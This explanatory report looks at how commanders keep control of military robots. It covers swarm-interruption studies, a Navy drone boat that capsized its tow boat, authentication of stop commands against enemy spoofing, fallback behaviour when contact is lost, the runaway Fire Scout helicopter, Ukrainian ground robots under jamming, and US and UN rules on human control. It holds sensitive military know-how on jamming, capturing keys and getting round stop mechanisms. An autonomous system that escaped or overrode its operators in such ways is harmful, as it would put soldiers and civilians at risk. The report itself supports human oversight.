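A commander who overrides the robot breaks even when the software is right about 86 percent of the time. Above that, he should step in only when he has a particular reason to think the robot is wrong. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal. If a wrong decision by the robot could kill someone and a needless override only causes a delay, overriding may be worthwhile even with very reliable software.

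### Interrupting swarms too often

Soldiers may find it hard not to interrupt their robots. In simulations run by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a company of 200 to 300 soldiers worked with large numbers of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* quotes an expert on the programme who found that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

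The experts in the article worried about the delay and the dependence on a radio link. They also worried that robots that do only what people tell them cannot discover tactics that people would not think of. The article shows that people interrupt swarms often, but it gives no figures comparing interrupted swarms with swarms left alone, so it doesn't show how much harm the interruptions do. The simulated world was also much simpler than a battlefield.

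Some swarms need time to settle after each command. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people directed 40 simulated robots in a search for targets. Whenever the operator ordered a new heading, each robot misjudged the direction, often by tens of degrees. Every two seconds it then adjusted its course towards the average of its neighbours' courses, until the group moved together. The researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone while it settles "neglect benevolence".

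If a swarm takes 30 seconds to settle after each order, it works as a group for only a quarter of the time when the operator sends an order every 40 seconds, and for three-quarters of the time when the operator sends one every two minutes.

The researchers also delayed communication by 10 seconds in each direction, so operators saw the effect of an order only after 20 seconds. In a third version, the display compensated for the delay by predicting where the robots would be.

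| Condition | Average number of orders | Average number of targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 |

With the delay, operators sent fewer orders and the swarm held together better, but they found fewer targets because they saw outdated robot positions. With the predictive display, they sent about a third fewer orders, and the number of targets they found did not differ significantly from the number found without a delay. The experiment therefore provides clearer support for giving operators better information than for keeping them from interrupting.

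There is also a mathematical case for waiting. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that in some mathematical models of a swarm, a later order gives a better result than an immediate one. They noted that people have a limited ability to judge the best moment, and developed a method for software to calculate it. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to time their orders almost as well, and that a display showing how close the robots are to agreement can help.

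The kind of order matters as well as the timing. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports on a simulated network of different types of uncrewed vehicles. Operators who ignored the software's prompts to consider new plans and forced rapid changes of their own increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) describes a related experiment in which people had the more suitable job of telling the vehicles where to search and which tasks to include, while the software worked out routes and schedules. This guidance improved performance by up to 50 percent, but it did not significantly improve tasks that needed fast, exact calculation.

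Indirect control can also work better than direct steering. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people had to herd 25 simulated swarm members into a pen. They herded an average of 20 into the pen when they worked through a helper robot that acted like a sheepdog, and 10 when they used direct remote control.

In these studies, interrupting the robots did the most harm when people redid the software's calculations or gave new orders before the robots had carried out the previous ones. It helped when people had information that the robots lacked. A commander could therefore ask operators to state that information before they interrupt a swarm, unless someone is in immediate danger.

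### The drone boat that nobody nearby could stop

On 23 June 2025, a few weeks before the collision off California, another Navy drone boat capsized the support boat towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

An excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) gives more detail. The drone's engine was in neutral and its autonomy software was off when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that removed the safety lock on the autonomy mode. Once this mode came on, the software tried to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it. The drone sped off, swung from side to side in front of the towboat and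 capsized it.

The towboat's captain was in the greatest danger and saw the problem at once, but he had no way to take control. With the captain in the water, the drone turned and came towards him at speed. Another captain drove his own boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out. He escaped serious injury. The incident lasted three minutes. The accounts do not say whether the operator on the dock tried to send a stop command. The only person with a stop button may be an operator who is too far away to understand what is happening, even when someone near the drone does.

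Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. A physical lock like this works well in a harbour because no radio message can open it, but it is less practical at sea, where somebody would have to go alongside to release it. Better locks would also not solve every problem. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both boat accidents resulted from a mix of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and other companies' autonomy software.

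### An enemy with the stop button

A portable stop button might have helped the towboat's captain, but each extra button gives an enemy another device that they could capture or imitate. If twenty supply robots obey any "stop" message, an enemy with a suitable transmitter can halt them all. But if the robots require too much proof of who sent the message, they may ignore a genuine command or obey it late.

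The usual protection against forged commands is authentication. The operator's radio uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message. The robot makes the same calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. Each message also carries a new number, so that an enemy cannot record a genuine stop command and replay it later. On a slow radio that carries 1,200 bits a second, a 128-bit code adds about a tenth of a second, and the robot travels half a metre in that time.

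Requiring a second person to approve the command adds a much longer delay. If that person takes 15 seconds, the total rises from 21 seconds to 36, and the robot covers 180 metres instead of 105. A second approval makes sense for permanent disabling, because a false command would destroy the robot. It makes much less sense for a pause, since a supply robot that stops by mistake can usually continue a few minutes later. For an armed robot in a fight, even a short false pause could get people killed, so the commander may accept a slower check. The second Patriot accident suggests that restarting should usually need more proof than stopping.

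A pause could also expire after two minutes unless the operator renews it. An enemy with a captured controller would then have to keep transmitting, which would help soldiers find him. But if the radio failed, a genuine pause would expire too, and the robot might drive in front of the ambulance. Expiry is therefore suitable only where the robot could safely move off by itself.

Keys create a similar conflict. If all twenty robots share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured robot can stop the other nineteen. Separate keys prevent this, but the operator's radio then has to send twenty messages. At a fifth of a second each, the last robot receives its command after four seconds and travels another 20 metres in that time. The radio should send the first message to the robot closest to causing harm.

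Authentication does not catch mistakes by people who are authorized to give orders. The message that released the drone boat came from one of the test's own operators, so even perfect authentication would have let it through. An enemy who cannot forge a stop command can still jam it, and then the robot has only the instructions it received before it left.

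## When contact is lost

When a robot loses contact, it stops sending reports, and its operator can no longer redirect, steer or stop it. The commander is left with only one of her three means of control, which is what she set before the robot left: its task, its movement limits and its fallback behaviour (what it does without contact).

Terrain, distance and jamming can all break contact with a robot. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute that his team in Afghanistan in 2013 regularly lost contact with its robot around buildings and ditches. This was the most common reason the robot's missions failed, and the team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand.

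The company that runs the link can also restrict it. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that on the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX limited Ukraine's military accounts on its Starlink satellite network without warning, at the request of the White House. Drones began to lose their connection above speeds ranging from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour. Ukraine's ground robots were too slow to reach those speeds, but many of them use the same network.

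Sometimes contact fails in only one direction. A jammer near the robot can drown out its receiver, blocking the operator's orders while the robot's reports still get through. The operator can then see the robot driving on but cannot stop it. The robot should therefore treat contact as lost, and begin its fallback behaviour, when it stops receiving messages from the operator.

It also needs a rule for how long a gap in contact must last before the robot reacts. Suppose the supply robot's link drops 20 times on one trip, 8 times for more than 5 seconds and once for more than 30. If the robot reacts after 5 seconds, it interrupts its trip 8 times. If it reacts after 30 seconds, it interrupts its trip only once, but at 100 metres a minute it drives 50 metres before reacting instead of 8.

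### Seven fallback behaviours

| Fallback behaviour | Main cost | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is an easy target and may block a track | Slow work close to people |
| Wait, then continue | It loses time, then drives on with nobody watching | A checked route with short, expected gaps |
| Return along the route | The load does not arrive | The early part of a supply trip |
| Move to regain signal | It leaves its task, often for exposed ground | Scouting among hills or buildings |
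| Finish the task | The task may no longer make sense | Delivery or evacuation on a known route |
| End the mission safely | The task fails, and somebody has to collect the robot | Flying, or work that needs a person's approval |
| Destroy itself | The army loses the robot, and people nearby may get hurt | Carrying secret equipment far from anyone friendly |

Stopping is the simplest response to program and the easiest for other people to predict. But a robot that stops in a valley with no signal will stay there until somebody fetches it. If the commander knows that nine in ten gaps in contact end within two minutes, she can tell the robot to wait that long before trying anything else. A gap that has lasted five minutes probably has a more persistent cause, and waiting longer gains little.

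Whether the robot should go back or go on depends on where it is. On the two-kilometre trip to the platoon, a robot that loses contact after 500 metres needs 5 minutes to return and 15 to deliver. After 1,500 metres, the times are reversed. If both directions are equally dangerous, it should turn back in the first half of the trip and go on in the second. The robot has just driven the route back, which is an advantage, but an enemy who saw it pass may have mined the track since. If it goes on, it may find that the platoon has moved, because nobody can send it the new location.

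Moving to regain signal works well when a hill is blocking it. The robot can return to the last place where it had contact, which may be only 200 metres back. Climbing to higher ground may restore the link sooner, but it also makes the robot easier to see. Neither helps much against a jammer that covers the whole area.

Self-destruction keeps a robot out of enemy hands, but it makes jamming far more valuable to the enemy. If twenty robots are programmed to destroy themselves after ten minutes without contact, the enemy can destroy all twenty by running one jammer for ten minutes. For most robots, it is better to erase the radio keys and stored route, which keeps them from the enemy and leaves a vehicle that the army can still recover.

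### Fallbacks for four kinds of robot

A commander can combine these behaviours by choosing one for the first few minutes and another in case contact does not return. The times below are only examples.

| Robot | At first | If contact does not return | Limit that stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot | Pull off the track and wait 2 minutes | Return from the first half of the route, deliver from the second | Stay off the ambulance track |
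| Scout | Go back to the last place with signal | Hide, keep recording, and come home at a set time | Enter no new ground |
| Armed robot | Lock the gun and move to the nearest cover | Withdraw to a collection point | Fire at nothing without a person's approval |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle at a set height for 5 minutes | Fly a set course home and land | Keep out of civilian airspace |

The scout can wait because its pictures are still useful an hour later. The armed robot's fallback has the most serious consequences. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, Ukrainian officers say that a single remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. If that robot had locked its gun and withdrawn whenever an enemy jammed it, the enemy could have entered the position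 unopposed. A commander who relies on an armed robot to hold a position needs a second link, or soldiers close enough to take over.

Everyone who might meet the robot should know what it will do if it loses contact. A mortar section that expects a supply robot to stop may fire on the track just as the robot drives back down it. The order also has to cover decisions that the robot would normally refer to the commander. The order in the fictional casualty evacuation didn't cover them, so the robot took its detour without an answer from the commander.

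For aircraft, a NASA-led experiment suggests that several fallbacks can work. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had twelve retired air traffic controllers manage busy simulated traffic in southern California that included one drone. When the drone lost its link, it did one of three things, depending on the trial: it turned for home after one minute, turned for home after eight, or kept to its programmed course. The researchers found no significant differences in safe separation between aircraft or in the controllers' workload, including when they compared these trials with ones in which nothing went wrong. A study of twelve people could have missed a modest difference. The drone also always flew as programmed, and its operator told the controllers what had happened.

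### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, from a naval air station in southern Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. A Navy spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, said the helicopter's software should have made it return to the airfield immediately and land.

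Instead the helicopter flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that it flew without control for about 20 minutes and that the intrusion alerted the continent's air defence command. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station while the helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington. They then ordered it to land at Webster Field, part of the same naval air station.

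The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives the apparent cause. A command reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-contact routine, and the software abandoned the routine. An admiral called this a "software logic flaw". The helicopter's transponder still alerted air traffic control to the lost communications.

The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts, wrote a software modification and restricted how they could operate. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reported that flights would resume on 20 September in Yuma, Arizona, instead of Maryland. Moving the tests to the desert put fewer people at risk if the fallback failed again, though it did not make the fallback more reliable.

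The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours before the incident. Those hours were a weak test of the fallback, because the fault occurred only when a command arrived at almost exactly the wrong moment. If such a fault appears in one of every 100 lost links, a series of 50 tests has about a 60 percent chance of missing it. Engineers are more likely to find it if they send commands just before, during and after the switch to the fallback. They can also give the aircraft a separate monitor, like the one that kept the X-62 inside its geofence, so that a fault in the lost-contact routine does not also disable the boundary.

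The Fire Scout's operators had a second ground station that worked. The Register also describes an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its lost-contact procedure. Its operators had not regained control when a crewed US fighter shot it down to keep it from crossing the border.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026, more than 1,000 a day, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. They completed 7,511 in January and 203,019 in the first eleven months of the year. UNITED24 Media reported about 2,900 operations in November 2025. Units record each mission in a battlefield management system, and specialists from a government technology programme check the results. The totals include only completed missions, so they do not show how many failed.

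Robots also lay and clear mines, and a few attack. In early November 2026, Russian sources reported an assault by 28 armed ground robots near Lyman (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Russian drones defeated the assault, according to Axe (2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

People still steer nearly all of these machines. Bidochko quotes the head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, who estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most of the others that makers call autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, and each additional drone generally needs another operator. The figure is one executive's estimate and covers more than ground robots, but researchers at the Czech University of Defence also describe many ground systems as mainly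 remote-controlled. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) cites field tests in which jamming completely blocked the connection between a ground robot and its control station.

Steering by hand requires a link that lasts for hours. Bidochko reports that designers built many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the most dangerous ground. At a typical top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, a 20-kilometre route takes at least 80 minutes each way. Units switch between four kinds of link:

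- Radio is simple, but hills and buildings block it and both sides' jammers disrupt it.
- Starlink reaches much farther and is harder to jam, but it often carries too little data for good video. Since mid-2026 Russia has used new jammers against its frequencies.
- Fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, but the robot has to trail it over ground where wheels or shellfire can cut it.
- A drone overhead can relay the signal past obstacles until its battery runs low or the enemy shoots it down.

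The robots do not last long. The head of Tencore, another manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a unit commander said that robots near Kupiansk once survived 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four, and blamed drones and mines. None of these figures counts losses to jamming separately. If jamming strands a robot on an open road and a drone then destroys it, the unit may record only the drone strike.

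In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, says communication is the hardest problem. He says a robot that loses its control channel either stops or goes out of control. Developers are therefore working on robots that can navigate without satellites and continue or return by themselves when the link fails.

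Recent trials are promising but limited. Software like that used on the Lava regiment's supply run could make robots less dependent on Starlink, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*. But an operator could correct the robot's path on that run, so the trial does not show how the robot would have managed without contact. In December, Tencore said its software had driven robots along a front-line route for 17 hours, according to Katola's (2026) *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*.

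### Does jamming force armies to grant more autonomy?

Many people who work on military robots expect jamming to push armies towards autonomy. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, that he expects Ukraine to work hard on it and probably succeed at scale. The argument has three premises:

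1. Links will fail.
2. A robot without a link is useless unless it decides alone.
3. A useless robot is worse than one that makes mistakes.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, but links do not fail everywhere or all the time. Ukraine completed more than 30,000 missions in one month with robots that people mostly steered by hand.

Premise 2 groups different abilities together as "deciding alone". A supply robot that has lost its link has to steer around craters and decide whether to go on or turn back, but it does not have to choose whom to shoot. For supply and evacuation, the premise therefore supports better navigation and a good fallback, which is roughly what Ukrainian developers are trying to build. The premise is much more accurate for an armed robot, because if a person has to approve each shot, the robot cannot fire without a link.

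Whether premise 3 is true depends on what the robot's mistakes cost. Let V be the value of finishing the task, C the harm that a serious mistake would do, and p the chance of such a mistake. Suppose that a robot which stops loses V and nothing else. Carrying on is then better when the expected gain, (1 − p) × V, is greater than the expected harm, p × C. This is true when:

p < V / (V + C)

If a mistake would mean losing the supply robot, and the robot is worth three deliveries, carrying on makes sense as long as p is below 25 percent. If the likely mistake is running over a soldier, and the commander considers that a thousand times as bad as a missed delivery, p has to be below about 0.1 percent. It may therefore make sense for the same robot to carry on across an empty field but stop beside a trench full of sleeping soldiers.

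The calculation is more troubling for an armed robot that protects a platoon, because soldiers may die if it stops firing. If that loss is as bad as the harm from a mistaken shot, the formula allows a p of up to 50 percent. This is the strongest argument for letting a jammed robot fire on its own. But the enemy chooses when to jam, and can do so when civilians or retreating soldiers are in front of the gun. An ordinary test would then underestimate the error rate.

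The argument also assumes that the robot can decide well enough where links fail. Jamming and terrain are often both worst near the front, where Noone reports that even drones with the latest machine vision have difficulty crossing the churned-up earth. Robots may therefore lose contact with their operators where operators are most needed.

#### Better links

An army can reduce the need for autonomy by giving each robot several links and software that switches between them. If radio fails on 20 percent of trips and the satellite link on 10 percent, both fail together on only 2 percent, provided the causes are unrelated. Two percent of November's total would still be about 635 missions. The causes are also often related. For example, a deep ravine can block both signals.

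Ukraine's dependence on one satellite company is harder to fix. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) advises Ukrainian commanders to consider a replacement. At least one large Ukrainian arms maker is rethinking its reliance on Starlink, but every alternative has "massive drawbacks", according to Altman's *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* (2026).

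#### Narrower tasks

Commanders can also limit robots to tasks that need few decisions. Bidochko finds that ground robots do best on repeated missions with known routes and a limited range of decisions, such as supply, evacuation and laying mines. Böhm and colleagues asked ten military practitioners to choose up to three roles with the most short-term potential. Nine chose supply, five chose evacuation and two chose direct fire support. None chose autonomous attack or replacing infantry. The sample is small, but the practitioners' choices match how Ukraine mostly uses its robots.

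This reply has the most evidence behind it and still allows robots some autonomy. A robot that follows a scanned route through a jammed valley is driving itself, even though the commander chose the route, the load and the fallback. The army gives up using robots for fast, unpredictable fighting where it cannot keep a link.

#### Not sending the robot

Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some drone missions in October 2026 after the satellite restrictions, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). Cancelling makes sense when the mission can wait or when a robot could do serious harm if it lost contact.

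For supply and evacuation, though, soldiers may have to go if the robot doesn't. Bidochko cites documented cases of Ukrainian soldiers walking as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Most commanders would send a robot that may get stuck without contact rather than four soldiers carrying a stretcher under enemy drones. But if the load is water that the platoon won't need until the next day, the commander can hold the robot back until the link returns.

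## How much control is enough

A commander can give a robot a boundary, a reporting schedule, a fallback and a stop button, and still not know whether these give enough control for the mission. Governments have argued about how much control is enough for more than ten years, though almost entirely for weapons. They mostly use three formulas, each of which can justify quite different amounts of control.

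### Three formulas

| Formula | Who uses it | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The US Department of Defense | People can exercise judgement over the use of force | Which level is appropriate, and whether anyone has to judge each target |
| "Meaningful human control" | The Red Cross and many supporters of a treaty | On the usual reading, trained operators, a tested design, time to step in and clear accountability | How much control is meaningful, and whether limits set in advance can replace stepping in |
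| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Negotiators in the UN talks | Both judgement and control, as much as the situation calls for | Who decides what a situation calls for |

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to search a 5-kilometre square for enemy radars, and nobody can contact it after launch. She could argue that she meets the American formula, because she judged beforehand that the square contained only enemy radars. She has some meaningful human control if limits and testing count, but none if it requires someone who can step in. Under the UN formula, the same launch might be acceptable over empty desert but not beside an airport.

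*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* notes that people who want to ban offensive autonomous weapons commonly demand meaningful human control. Some people who do not want a ban also support it. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook finds that autonomous weapons do not inherently break the laws of war, but still recommends meaningful human control as an additional standard. Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command, which puts more of the control before the mission.

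### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) never defines "appropriate levels", but it does contain more specific rules. It applies only to weapons, not to unarmed platforms such as supply robots or scouts, and it excludes mines.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The Harpy, which looks for a class of target, is therefore autonomous, while a homing missile fired at a chosen tank is semi-autonomous. American policy relies on this distinction, which Schraagen calls superficial. Tan (2026) finds in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous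 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Three of the directive's rules correspond closely to movement limits, status reports and the power to shut down:

- **Time and area.** A weapon has to complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing.
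- **Feedback.** The operator's display has to provide "transparent feedback on system status" and be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions are his and which are the machine's.
- **Activation and deactivation.** Trained operators need clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

The first rule is useful under jamming because a munition that runs out of time and cannot reach its operator must end the attack. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander who intends a munition to search for targets across a whole province for twelve hours satisfies the rule if the munition stays in the province and stops on time.

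The directive also sets no reporting interval, and it does not require every autonomous weapon to let an operator override it. Only the "operator-supervised" class must let an operator step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles also state that designers should make it possible to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither text specifies whether these controls must still work without the radio link.

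Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A weapon may need a new review if engineers later change its software, or if the army wants to use it in a substantially different environment or against different targets. For example, approval for use at sea would not normally cover a version meant for city streets.

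Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if they target equipment and not people. This exemption covers the kind of job Patriot was doing in 2003 when it shot down two friendly aircraft. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, which is most likely in a war.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive added no major new limits but turned a vague review into a procedure that officials can follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both judgements are fair, because the directive is reasonably strong on testing and approval before a weapon reaches the troops but vague about how much control a commander has to keep afterwards.

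### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the formula more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft of the annual defence bill keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a means for people to intervene or terminate
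- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people controlling it
- records of how it selected its targets

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow the Pentagon to build lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

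The list makes supervision a general requirement, so it would rule out some weapons that the directive permits. But it is hard to apply to a weapon that has lost contact, because an operator cannot supervise a jammed munition or take manual control of it. A timer that disarms the munition might count as a means of termination, but not as supervision. The Pentagon would need either a narrower rule for such weapons or a ban on launching them where the link is likely to fail.

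Testing is another weak point. The draft assigns it to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If there are too few testers, an army can formally meet a requirement for tested reliability and still know little about the weapon.

### Where American policy stands in December 2026

The 2023 directive still applies, as far as is publicly known. The Senate text was a committee draft, and the House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The House committee released the bill's final text on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

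The Pentagon is reorganising to use more robots. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command as a way to speed up the adoption of robots across all the armed services. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

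The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not act, the memo's signatories expect the defense secretary to delegate whatever authority he already has.

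Hegseth wants the command to both buy and use robots. Under the directive, the services design and test weapons, while combatant commands must use them within the approved limits. A command that buys and uses robots could correct a faulty one faster, because the people who see it fail would also control the money to fix it. It would also be under pressure to field robots quickly, so it would need independent testers even more than the services do now.

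### Two more years of UN talks

States in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

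On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the agreement a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described it as watered down. Armies that buy autonomous weapons in the next two years will therefore have no new international rule on how much control they must keep.

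### Six factors for the commander

All of these texts concern weapons, but most military robots carry supplies, fetch casualties or keep watch. Even for a weapon, the commander has to work out for herself what level of judgement is "appropriate" on a particular evening. Six factors cover most of what she needs to consider:

- **Possible harm:** the worst result that a mistake could plausibly have
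- **Reversibility:** whether anyone could undo the mistake in time
- **Clutter:** how many people and objects the robot could confuse with something else
- **Time pressure:** how long the decision can wait
- **Quality of the link:** how likely a report or command is to arrive in time
- **Tested reliability:** how often the robot has made this decision correctly in similar conditions

Time pressure and a poor link make delegation more useful but not safer, because the robot is as likely to make a wrong decision as it would be if the operator had plenty of time and a good signal. The commander should therefore use the other four factors to decide whether the robot may make the decision. If the robot may not decide, and no person could decide in time, she has to change the mission, for example by choosing a smaller area, placing soldiers close enough to take over, or keeping the robot back.

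A robot's test record can easily make it look more reliable than it is. If a robot has made a decision n times without a serious mistake, its true rate of mistakes could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After 300 runs without a serious mistake, the rate could be as high as about 1 percent. To show that a robot has less than a 0.1 percent chance of running over a soldier on each run, the army needs about 3,000 runs without such an accident. Ukraine's ground robots complete that many missions in about three days, but people steer nearly all of them, so the missions provide little evidence of what the software would do alone.

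### Four missions

The grades below are typical, and a commander would adjust them to the terrain. "Overwatch" means covering other troops from a good position while they move, ready to fire at anyone who attacks them.

| Factor | Supply run | Scouting | Mine clearing | Armed overwatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Medium: it could run someone over | Medium: it could give away the unit or miss an enemy | High: a missed mine can kill | High: it could shoot the wrong person |
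| Reversibility | Good until a collision | Poor once the enemy has seen it | Poor once people use the lane | None after firing |
| Clutter | Low on a checked track, higher near the trench | Varies along the route | High: scrap metal, stones and rubble | Low on open ground, very high in a town |
| Time pressure | Low | Low | Low, except during an attack | High |
| Link | Often weak | Often weak | Usually good, with the operator nearby | Has to be good |
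| Tested reliability | Good on mapped routes, poor elsewhere | Similar for driving, less certain for finding the enemy | Depends on the type of mine and soil | Poor for telling people apart |

These grades lead to four different orders.

| Mission | Limits | Reports | Takeover power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply run | A corridor along the checked track, and walking pace near people | At set times, and at once if it stops or meets anyone | The operator can pause or redirect it, and the platoon can stop it with a button on the robot |
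| Scouting | A large permitted area, a time to return, and no entry near friendly patrols | Short bursts, with a picture of anything important | The operator can recall it or change its task |
| Mine clearing | A marked lane, with everyone outside the blast distance | Every suspicious object, and every strip it could not check | A person approves each detonation and opens the lane |
| Armed overwatch | Separate boundaries for movement and fire | Live video and the state of the gun whenever it is unlocked | A person approves each target, and the gun locks if the link fails |

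The supply robot can choose its path inside the corridor without its operator's approval, because a wrong turn there delays it by only a few minutes. It should have less freedom in the last fifty metres, where sleeping soldiers add obstacles and could be hurt, and where its operator cannot see what is behind the next bush. Soldiers who can see the robot need their own way to stop it.

A scouting robot can have the widest freedom of movement, because it is often out of contact and can usually wait or turn back without hurting anyone. Its reports need closer control than its movements. If it misses a tank under a net and reports that a valley is empty, the commander may send a platoon into an ambush. She should require pictures and a list of the places the robot could not see, and have a person check them before anyone relies on its report.

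A robot can do the slow work of searching for mines by itself, but declaring a lane safe is a far more serious decision. If the robot finds 98 percent of mines and the lane contains 20, the chance that it finds them all is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so about one such lane in three would still have a mine in it. A second pass with a different kind of sensor, equally good and unlikely to miss the same mines, would reduce this to less than one lane in a hundred. The engineer who opens the lane therefore needs to know how many passes the robot has made and with which sensors, which is much more informative than a live video of it working.

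Overwatch is the hardest of the four because the factors conflict. An enemy machine gunner can hit several soldiers in ten seconds, and an operator may need that long to recognise him and approve the shot. The commander can save some of that time by having the operator select targets beforehand. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous when software chooses "timing of when to fire", so long as an operator has selected the target. If scouts have seen a machine gun in a bunker, the operator could select the bunker and let the robot fire when the gun does. The approval should expire after a few minutes, in case the enemy leaves and somebody else takes shelter there.

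#### What the robot platoon suggests

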